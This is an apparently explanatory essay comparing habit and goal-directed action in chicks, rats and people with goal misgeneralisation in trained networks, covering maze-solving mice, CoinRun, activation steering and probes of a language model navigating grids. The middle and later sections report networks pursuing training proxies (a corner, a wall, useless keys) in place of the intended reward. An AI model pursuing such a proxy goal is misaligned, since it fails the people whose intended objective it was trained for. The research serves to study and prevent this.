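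When only the cup moved, a strip of glitter tape on the runway wall marked where chick and cup would meet. Nine of the ten chicks in this condition managed four successes in a row from the farthest starting position, 53.3 cm away, but all nine then got worse. According to Hershberger, they first learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat, but later began turning too early, and once a chick had turned towards the cup, it always chased the cup away. Some walked slowly in the right direction, pecking at the wall, then wheeled round and lunged at the food. These chicks seem to have learned which way to go but been unable to stop themselves from running at food they could see.

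Chick No. 3 did much better, failing on only six of its last 60 trials, although everything it could see moved. It faced the side wall, stretched its neck so that it was looking above the cup, and sidestepped left until it was level with another piece of tape, fixed directly over the food. Whenever it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the other chicks, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. It had found a second action that worked, but it had not changed how it approached food. Spoiling the food might have shown whether it sidestepped for the sake of the food.

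Very young chicks therefore follow something close to a fixed rule of walking towards visible food, and this rule would work almost anywhere outside Hershberger's laboratory. The experiment is good evidence only about this action, and the same chicks may perform other actions because of their results.

### Rewarding people for doing nothing

Contingency degradation means changing the link between an action and its outcome. *The three principles of action* describes how an experimenter might do this with rats, by making a lever press that used to deliver food prevent its delivery instead. A rat that presses the lever to get food should then stop pressing.

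The usual measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

ΔP is positive when acting makes the outcome more likely and negative when acting makes it less likely. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used ΔP to design a game for students. A shape appeared on a screen for two minutes at a time, and in each second the player could press a key or not. During training, pressing won coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing won none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test blocks, the probability of winning coins stayed at 0.6 for pressing but rose to 0.9 for not pressing, so ΔP fell to −0.3. A player who pressed in every second of a test block would win about 72 times, while one who never pressed would win about 108 times.

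To see whether practice made players slower to adapt, Molinero and colleagues trained each of them much more on one shape than on another. In the first experiment, players had 24 blocks of training with one shape and six with the other, spread over three days. These are the average presses per second.

| Experiment | Players | More practised: training, then test | Less practised: training, then test |
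|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.90, then 0.38 | 0.88, then 0.36 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.92, then 0.62 | 0.88, then 0.63 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91, then 0.40 | 0.91, then 0.38 |

People pressed much less once pressing cost them money, and extra practice did not clearly change the size of this drop. Most players could also say that pressing had begun to prevent rewards. The players adjusted when their actions worked against them, which Hershberger's chicks could not do.

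However, coins kept arriving during the test blocks, so players could adjust by results alone. A program that shifted towards whatever had earned more coins in the last few seconds would also have stopped pressing, without understanding why. Passing this version of the test is therefore weaker evidence for the belief criterion than passing a devaluation test is for both criteria, since a rat that stops pressing for spoiled pellets without tasting them again must already know what the lever does.

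### Other reasons for carrying on

An animal that keeps pressing after the food has lost its value may be acting out of habit, or it may not know that the value has changed.

Rats apparently have to learn from experience what an outcome is worth in a given state. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that rats adjust to a shift from hunger to thirst, provided that they have at some point consumed both the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for a sugar solution and then makes them thirsty, expecting them to want the solution more than dry food. If the rats lack the relevant experience, their behaviour may not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it isn't goal-directed.

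Short and long training are hard to compare because a rat that has pressed more has usually also eaten more pellets while hungry. In one set of experiments, rats were trained while hungry and tested when they weren't. Eating a few pellets without hunger before the test was not enough to make the longer-trained rats press less. This was because of the extra pellets they had eaten while hungry, not the extra pressing. After more meals without hunger, they pressed less too. Their persistent pressing had looked like a habit, but it came at least partly from a well-founded belief that the pellets were good.

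People can also miss the change. Some of Molinero and colleagues' players kept pressing through the test blocks, and these tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing brought coins. Given that belief, pressing was a sensible way to pursue the goal. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of devaluation experiments. They argue that when the procedure doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough, researchers wrongly count goal-directed actions as habits.

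The change may also give no reason to act differently. If ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3, pressing is less useful than before but still makes reward more likely, so when pressing has no downside, the best policy is to keep pressing. The same was true for the mouse on ice when the floor got a little worse without reversing. Molinero and colleagues make this objection to an earlier experiment by Vaghi and colleagues, who found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than others when the link between pressing and reward was weak. The extra presses came mainly when ΔP was low but still positive, so they may show only that the patients were keen to win. Extra presses when ΔP was negative would have been better evidence of habit.

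Finally, an animal may know that the outcome is worthless but be unable to stop itself, as was perhaps the case with the chicks that lunged at the cup. De Wit and colleagues point out that the usual tasks can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control over behaviour, since either would keep someone responding for a devalued reward. They suggest that weak control is the better explanation when people with compulsive disorders fail devaluation tests.

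### Whether practice produces habits

Textbook accounts explain Adams's result by supposing that two systems compete to control behaviour. One chooses actions for their outcomes, and the other links situations directly to movements and grows stronger with repetition. If that is right, enough practice should turn almost any rewarded action into a habit, in people as well as in rats.

De Wit and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had shown this in people. In that experiment, reported by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate their fill of one. Fifteen people who had practised for three days were less sensitive to the change than 16 who had practised for one. De Wit and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and did not find it in any of them.

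In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. One group practised twice with each warning signal, the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and showed the signals again without delivering any shocks. Pedal presses fell by an average of 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and 2 for the other. The groups didn't differ reliably in how well they told the two wrists apart.

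This task was easy, since students could ignore one side of the screen. The next experiment therefore used pictures in the centre of the screen to warn of an unpleasant noise in one ear, with 4, 48 or 96 practice trials for each picture. Again people largely stopped responding to pictures linked to the ear that was now safe. The group with the most practice was, if anything, better at this than the middle group. A third experiment compared 32 repetitions with 160 in a game where a "stock market crash" made some coins worthless, and the last two tried to replicate the work of Tricomi and colleagues directly. More practice didn't produce stronger habits in any of these experiments.

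A few days of key-pressing is far less practice than goes into a real habit such as locking the front door, and de Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have worked. But the effect was originally reported after three days, and their two direct replications should have had a fair chance of finding it if it were as large as it first appeared. Molinero and colleagues' three preregistered experiments make it harder still to blame the choice of test. The data favoured no effect of extra practice over an effect by about 7 to 1 in the first experiment and 6 to 1 in the second, but by only 2.6 to 1 in the corresponding comparison in the third.

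The evidence from rats is also less uniform than the textbook account suggests. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats trained to press a lever for alcohol drank either alcohol or sugar water before a test without rewards. They pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. With the extra training, some rats became less sensitive to what they had just drunk, while others became more sensitive.

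The reward schedule may be part of the explanation. These rats got alcohol after a varying number of presses, three on average, so pressing faster got them more. On other schedules, a reward becomes available after a varying time and one press collects it, so pressing faster gets hardly anything extra. Actions tend to be more sensitive to devaluation on the first kind of schedule than on the second, apparently because an animal keeps better track of what its effort is for when that effort visibly affects how much it gets. Adams's rats got a pellet with every press but still formed a habit, so the schedule can't be the only factor.

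Habits do appear in people when they have too little time to think. In an experiment described by Molinero and colleagues, Hardwick and colleagues gave people extensive practice at one set of responses and then taught them a partly different set. People slipped back into the old responses when they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Luque and colleagues found that after three days of training, people chose the right response in a devaluation test, but had more difficulty switching away from a well-practised response when they had to answer within half a second. The extra difficulty disappeared when they had four seconds.

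It seems that practice creates a habit in people and that the slower system overrides it when there is time. This would explain why tests that give people plenty of time don't detect the habit. Du and Haith suggest another reason, that withholding a response is easier to control than replacing it with another. The tests with the safe wrist and the key that cost money required people only to withhold a response. But Adams's rats also only had to stop pressing a lever, and the well-practised ones kept pressing. Du and Haith's reason therefore can't explain the difference between rats and people without a further assumption about how well rats can restrain themselves.

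## Trained maze-solving networks when the goal is moved

If the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze, a network that looks for cheese and a network that heads for the corner get the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks under conditions like these and then moved the reward. They define goal misgeneralisation as a network acting capably in a new situation but getting little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than its training reward. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where the network does nothing sensible in the new situation. Both failures lead to low reward, so the score alone doesn't show whether the network has a different goal or no goal at all.

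Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to be varied enough for the network to learn real skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of moves. There also has to be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. They expect networks to learn proxies that are easier to recognise than the reward or that occur more often.

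### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level. It didn't ignore the coin completely, though. They calculated how often a player that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident, and the network reached it more often than that.

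A network that runs to the end may be trying to reach the wall or may just be going right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Its critic, the part that predicts reward, gave its highest ratings just in front of the wall, and across 950 images a visible coin made no discernible difference to the ratings. So the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

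The network follows a far more elaborate version of the clockwork toy's rule, "go right", because it also copes with enemies and obstacles. But the rule specifies only a direction, so nothing in the level would count as achieving it. This network may be closer to a system that follows a fixed rule and reacts well to obstacles than to one with a different goal.

The maze experiments give clearer cases because the networks at least head for a destination. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze experiment, they trained a network to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line was in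 the way.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a mouse that chooses the gem has misgeneralised if its designer wanted lines, but presumably not if the designer wanted yellow things. This follow-up repeated the test in 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends and got the same result. It also notes that even a network acting at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching one is not in itself a sign of skill. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which ranks coloured shapes by how often trained agents choose them, extends this kind of test to many pairs of objects.

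In a third game, the proxy was a means to the reward. The mouse collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the mouse still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

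### A different goal or none

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition by applying Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote programs to produce four kinds of track. Under the agent hypothesis, the goal could be any accessible square or "wherever the reward is". A device could react only to what was directly in front of it. As with the balloons, a lower score means a better prediction.

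| Track | Agent score | Device score | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the reward in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the reward has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the reward wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The tracks in the second and third rows both show a failure to generalise, but the method treats them very differently. The system in the second row walks straight to an empty square, and it looks as much like an agent as the one that always finds the reward. The system in the third row wanders until it meets a familiar route, and it looks more like a device. Moving the reward therefore shows that the system in the second row doesn't pursue the reward, but not that it pursues nothing.

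The check is weaker than the probabilities suggest. The tracks came from programs written to behave in these four ways, so the check shows that the definition sorts clear examples correctly, not that it would sort real networks correctly. The devices on the list were also very simple and couldn't tell one empty square from another. A table with one direction for each of the 400 squares could produce the second track perfectly, because the track's destination never changes. The figure of 0.9999 therefore shows only that a goal explains the track better than a short reflex does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

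### Systems that behave alike until something changes

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) worked with trained networks throughout. They built pairs of systems that succeed about equally often in ordinary trials, and looked for a change to the gridworld that would tell the two apart. The table shows the probability that a system reaches the correct end of the maze or collects the reward in three of their gridworlds.

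| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, floor always matched the pill in training | 0.996 | 0.536 |
| T-maze, floor and pill varied separately | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Corridor with a cue, no memory | 0.990 | 0.107 |
| Corridor with a cue, memory | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Room, reward only in the south in training | 0.965 | 0.230 |
| Room, reward anywhere in training | 0.988 | 0.985 |

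In the T-maze, a pill at the end of one arm gives the reward, and the floor is either grass or sand. One network had trained only in mazes where the type of floor indicated which arm held the pill. Another had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position, and it went to the pill whatever the floor was. The two networks would have looked the same in any number of trials where the floor still indicated the correct arm. When the experimenters placed the pill at random, the first network went to the correct end only about half the time, as expected if it went by the floor alone. When they changed the floor, it went to the side that matched the new floor in about 99% of trials, which confirmed that it was following the floor.

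In the corridor, a tile at the start shows which end holds the reward, but the network sees only one square around itself and soon loses sight of the tile. The network without memory solved this by walking along the wall on the correct side, so its position indicated which end to go to. Both networks looked equally persistent until the experimenters pushed them against the opposite wall. The network without memory then followed that wall to the wrong end, while the one with memory crossed back, changing its path to reach the same end, as James's Romeo does.

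The third pair shows why it matters how a system fails. The network that had only found rewards in the south of the room collected 71% of those in the west, 51% of those in the east and 23% of those in the north. Déletang and colleagues recorded only whether it collected the reward. If it spent the failed trials searching the south, it had a slightly different goal from the intended one. If it wandered, it lacked the skill to find things elsewhere. The steady fall in success with distance from the south suggests that some of its skill carried over, but the success rates aren't enough to tell which failure it was.

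Another of their gridworlds has a key, a door and a reward behind the door. When the door was closed, both networks picked up the key in 99.8% of trials. When the door was open, the network trained with both open and closed doors picked up the key in 51% of trials, while the one trained only with closed doors picked it up in 99.6%. The second network collects the key whether or not it is useful, like the mouse with too many keys. It still got the reward in nearly every trial, so anyone who looked only at rewards would have missed this.

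Forcing one system to act can also show which of two systems is responding to the other. Déletang and colleagues put a red and a blue player in a corridor, where they always stepped at the same moment. One chose its direction at random and the other copied it, with occasional mistakes. From observation alone, the probability that blue was the leader stayed at exactly one half. After the experimenters forced red to step left, the probability rose to 0.82 if blue stepped right and fell to 0.36 if blue stepped left. One forced step is informative but not conclusive, because a leader would match it half the time by chance.

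In each of these cases, the experimenters had to think of the right thing to change. Déletang and colleagues admit that it was easy to suspect the floor in the T-maze and that the general problem is much harder. They had also determined what some of the networks would respond to by choosing what to train them on, which nobody can do with a network whose training is unknown.

### A mouse drawn to two places

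The mouse in the corner experiment seems to have a single, wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a square region in the upper right, which ranged from one square to 15 by 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the mouse trained with a 5-by-5 region.

The researchers generated 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse came to a fork, with one path leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The network's makers present it as an example of goal misgeneralisation, but it reached the intended goal, the cheese, in 71.4% of these mazes, even though its training had never required it to look outside that region.

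The mouse's choice depended strongly on where the cheese was. In plots that the team posted online, the mouse always found cheese inside the training region, and it generally did worse the farther away the cheese was. Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether it would reach the cheese in mazes they had held back. Predicting "yes" every time would be right in 71.4% of cases. A statistical model was right in 82.4% using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line.

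If the mouse planned its route, its choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. But straight-line distance still helped to predict its choice after controlling for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. They are more cautious in their appendix, because the two distances are usually correlated and their effects are difficult to separate. Their caution seems wise, since an earlier analysis had found that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, and Peli Grietzer's follow-up showed that this was a statistical artefact.

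Mini and colleagues describe the mouse as having several goals that depend on context. This fits better than "it wants the corner" or "it wants the cheese", since each of those predicts the wrong choice in many mazes. But a single goal that gives some value to both the cheese and the corner, like that of the mouse that liked cheese and warmth, would also make the mouse go to nearby cheese and pass up distant cheese. So would a rule with no goal, such as "head up and to the right unless there is cheese close by". In some mazes the mouse ended up at neither the cheese nor the corner, which suggests that even its attraction to the corner is only approximate.

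A mouse that misses the moved cheese may therefore have no goal, a different goal, or an interest in cheese that something else outweighs in that maze. One failed trial can't distinguish these. Several trials with the cheese at different distances would help, because a mouse whose only goal was the corner would ignore the cheese at every distance. Mini and colleagues found that mice trained with the smallest regions, one square or 2-by-2, behaved this way and never pursued cheese outside the top right of the maze.

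### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A network's internal activity might show what goal it is pursuing more directly than its moves do. Xu and Rivera's classifier, which distinguished solved policies from random ones, couldn't identify that goal. It would probably class a mouse that walks straight to the wrong corner as goal-directed, just like one that finds the cheese, because both move equally purposefully. Results from policies in tiny worlds are also a poor guide to a network with millions of weights.

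Mini and colleagues looked inside the network for a representation of the goal. Their network has 3.5 million weights and processes a picture of the maze in layers. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They moved the cheese, watched how the numbers changed, and found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested whether the 11 channels affect its moves by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. If the channels mainly transmit the cheese's location, the swap should change the mouse's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it was the same. Since some moves changed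 even when the location was the same, the channels also carry some other information.

The effect was much smaller over the whole maze. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the mouse's move probabilities changed by 1.26% when the other maze had cheese in a random location and 0.88% when it had cheese in the same location. For 11 channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The averages may be so small because the mouse has little to decide at most squares, but the channels still explain its behaviour less well than the results at the fork suggest.

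The team could also steer the mouse directly by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to 5.5. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right, where real cheese also attracted it less.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and averaged the probability of each correct step on the way to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the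 team didn't find.

Another method changed the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese and again without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference as the mouse moved through the maze made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They used a similar procedure for the top-right corner. Adding the corner difference made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner difference while subtracting the cheese difference produced both effects.

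### A goal or a belief

The team described the channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their online write-up asked why they didn't just say that channel 55, which they had edited, encoded the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a target, so changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. The reader accepted that such edits can redirect the mouse but doubted that they would reliably control a more intelligent system, because a system that made complicated plans might respond to a false belief in unforeseen ways.

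The evidence mostly supports the reader's description. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. The difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. We would expect this if the difference meant "there is cheese here", but not if it meant "cheese is worth having". The first meaning would also explain why adding the difference did nothing, since the mouse could already see the cheese. If a channel held the goal itself, the mouse should have gone wherever the team put the high number, but it ignored distant edits much as it ignored distant cheese.

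However, the mouse gained only by approaching cheese during training, so the signals "cheese is here" and "go here" would come on together in every training maze, and later layers could treat them as the same signal. Further training with a penalty for reaching the cheese would help to separate them, much as psychologists spoil a food for rats. The edit could then be repeated. If the same channels still tracked the cheese, but the edit now drove the mouse away from the chosen square, the channels would encode a location, and another part of the network would determine whether the mouse approached or avoided it.

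Work on the same network's last layers also suggests that detecting the cheese and pursuing it are separate steps. An online study, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, reports that many channels in the final convolutional layer signal a direction to move in. These signals lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. The channels that Mini and colleagues found can track the cheese outside the training region too, so when the mouse passes it by, the likely reason is that later layers don't use its location.

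### How often the cheese has to move

The problem arises when the reward never moves during training, so the obvious remedy is to move it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the network went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the trained network collected coins wherever they were. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that enlarging the region where the cheese could appear also helped, but the mouse continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

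Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to teach a mouse to seek the cheese. Suppose that reaching the cheese earns 1 and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average of at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best result, it may produce this mouse. Their theorem generalizes the example. When the share of levels that separate the reward from its proxy is no larger than the margin by which training can fall short, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as a success. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it makes no assumption about which policies a network tends to learn.

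Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose training the mouse to minimise regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result in each maze. The corner-going mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when the cheese is somewhere the mouse never visits. An opponent that picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep choosing those with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to it. They prove that a policy which comes close to minimising its worst regret must also come close to the best possible result after the cheese moves.

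They compared the two approaches in three kinds of maze. The share of levels that separate the reward from its proxy ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mixture.

| Maze | Proxy | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the dish | About 1% |
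| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice did badly at the intended task but still scored highly on the proxy, so they had kept their skills. The share needed differed between the mazes, and 2% was enough in CoinRun, which suggests that no single percentage is enough in every environment.

The regret-based methods keep a stock of levels and replay those on which the network falls furthest short of the highest possible score. In the corner maze, when 1% of the underlying levels separated the two goals, every version produced networks that reliably found the cheese, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced version also made altered copies of useful levels and used a path-finding program to calculate the highest possible score. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of levels separating the goals, including one in 100,000. With no such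 levels, it could still succeed if its alterations could move the cheese out of the corner.

Outside a small maze, nobody can usually calculate the highest possible score, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried using the network's best score so far on each level. With keys and chests, this estimate made the most flexible method perform worse than ordinary training. Levels with many keys and few chests reveal whether a mouse collects too many keys, but a mouse that does so seldom scores well on them, even by chance. Its best score on these levels therefore stayed low, which made the estimated regret small, and the method passed over the levels that were most needed for training.

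All of these methods also need someone who can build levels that separate the goals and reward the right behaviour in them. If every available maze has the cheese in the corner, the rewards can't favour a mouse that wants cheese over one that wants the corner. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues, in which a network is meant to detect unfamiliar situations and get instructions from an expert, at a penalty.

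## A language model finding its way across a grid

The maze networks had to learn their goal from rewards and could learn the wrong one. A language model can get its goal from an instruction instead, without any training on mazes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked one such model to cross a series of grids. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, then searched the network's internal activity for a map of the grid to see whether its mistakes would have been good moves on that map.

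The model is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It receives the grid as rows of symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasons in writing, names one direction, and gets the updated grid before its next move.

### Moves compared with the shortest path

Arghal and colleagues made ten random grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density. Sizes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and densities from an empty room to a maze with no loops. The model tried each grid ten times. Because it sometimes moved back and forth between squares, the researchers stopped any attempt that reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

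A move counted as right if it lay on a shortest path. The model made the right move 97.3% of the time on the 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on the 15-by-15 grids. Walls made a bigger difference than grid size. The model made no mistakes in empty rooms, but a third of its moves in the full mazes were wrong.

A system with a goal and limited skill would behave this way, but a much simpler system might behave similarly. The rule "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" always works in an empty room but fails more often as walls are added, because the shortest path then more often starts by leading away from the goal. The decline in accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that the model works out routes.

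### Ruling out other explanations

The study belongs to Project Telos, a research programme led by Mario Giulianelli of University College London. It aims to rule out other explanations for a system's success one at a time. It starts with plain grids, since a system that fails there may simply lack the skill. A system that has memorised a route will fail when a wall blocks it. One that heads for a particular square will keep going there after the goal moves. One that repeats a fixed series of moves will go wrong if someone moves it to a different square halfway through.

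The published study changed the grid before the model started. Its four transformations all preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest-path length, but each guards against a slightly different shortcut.

| Change to the grid | What worse results could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | A preference for one side |
| Quarter turn | Greater skill along rows than along columns |
| Start and goal swapped | Greater skill in one direction along the same route |
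| Rows turned into columns | Confusion between row and column numbers |

Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or chose the right move. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because opposite effects on different grids can cancel out. Suppose the model were much worse at going left than right. Mirroring would make the grids with the goal on the left easier and those with the goal on the right harder. If the random grids favoured neither side, there would be no overall shift to detect. Mirroring only the grids with the goal on the left would reveal the bias.

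Moving the goal or the agent halfway through would add little for GPT-OSS-20B. The model gets the whole grid before every move and no record of its earlier moves, so either change would just give it another grid. These tests will be more informative for systems with a memory. The study lacks a test like the one from the icy floor. "UP" moved the agent up in every grid, so the results don't show whether the model would choose differently if its moves had different effects.

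### Keys with nothing to open

In a more complex grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 attempts, and 98.7% of its moves were right. A model that always stepped towards the goal would have got stuck at the door, so this is the study's best behavioural evidence that the model can choose a move because of what it leads to later.

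When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. However, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. As many as two of the four possible moves lead closer to any given square, which makes the 75% less striking.

Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it. Chance could easily produce this gap in about 100 attempts of each kind.

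Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. This is plausible, but the prompt may also contribute. It explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, which gives the model some reason to treat a key as important. The model might stop collecting useless keys if the prompt no longer mentioned doors, unlike Langosco and colleagues' mouse, which collected them because of its training.

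### Reading a map out of the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at three marker tokens just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as wall, open floor, agent or goal. Applying the probe to every square produces what they call a cognitive map.

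The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. Depending on grid size, it correctly labelled 72–100% of the squares that held the agent and 83–99% of those that held the goal, but it also gave these labels to many other squares. On their conference poster, Arghal and colleagues report that only 7% of the squares labelled "goal" on the 15-by-15 grids were the goal, which works out at about a dozen squares labelled "goal" per grid. When they kept only the square the probe rated most likely to be the goal, it was the true goal 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest, although the average miss was less than two squares.

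The researchers conclude that the model has a coarse map of the grid. Some of the coarseness may come from the probe. A 15-by-15 grid has one goal among 225 squares, but the researchers repeated the rare kinds of square in the probe's training data until all kinds were equally common. A probe trained on such data will tend to label too many squares as goals.

The coordinates also make the overall accuracy hard to interpret. The paper's example grids have walls around the edge, so a probe could label those squares correctly from their coordinates alone. On a 7-by-7 grid, the edge accounts for 24 of the 49 squares. The paper gives no results for a probe trained only on coordinates, so we can't tell how much of the 70% comes from the network's activations.

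A linear probe, which can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add them up, reached just 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the network stores the map in a non-linear form. But this probe can't compare the coordinates it receives with a position stored in the activations, so it would probably do badly even if the network stored that position in a simple form. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) recovered the visible part of the map very accurately with a linear probe in *Represented but Not Used*, though they used a different set-up and smaller grids.

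The map becomes harder to decode once the model has reasoned about its move. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares that the probe identifies falls from 83% to 56%. The share of walls it identifies stays at 68%, as we might expect if the probe identifies many of them from the coordinates.

Meanwhile, the next move becomes easier to decode after reasoning. Another probe, which predicts the model's next ten moves all at once, gets the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Activations from before reasoning are better for predicting the first five moves together. With them, the probe gets all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

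Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice. The results for the first move support this. The longer predictions are weaker evidence of a plan, because paths often run straight for several squares. A probe that has learned this will beat random guessing even if the activations contain little information beyond the first direction.

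### Moves that fit the decoded map

A move that is wrong on the true grid may be right on the map the model is using. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing the model's moves with the shortest path on each decoded map.

| Grids | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
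| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Full maze | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves on the actual grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

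If the model acted on its own map, and the probe recovered that map, the decoded map should predict the model's moves better than the true grid does. It predicts them slightly worse in every row of the table. On the 15-by-15 grids, about 21 of every 100 moves were mistakes on the true grid. About 13 of those were right on the decoded map, but roughly 13 other moves were right on the true grid and wrong on the decoded map, so using the decoded map doesn't reduce the number of apparent mistakes.

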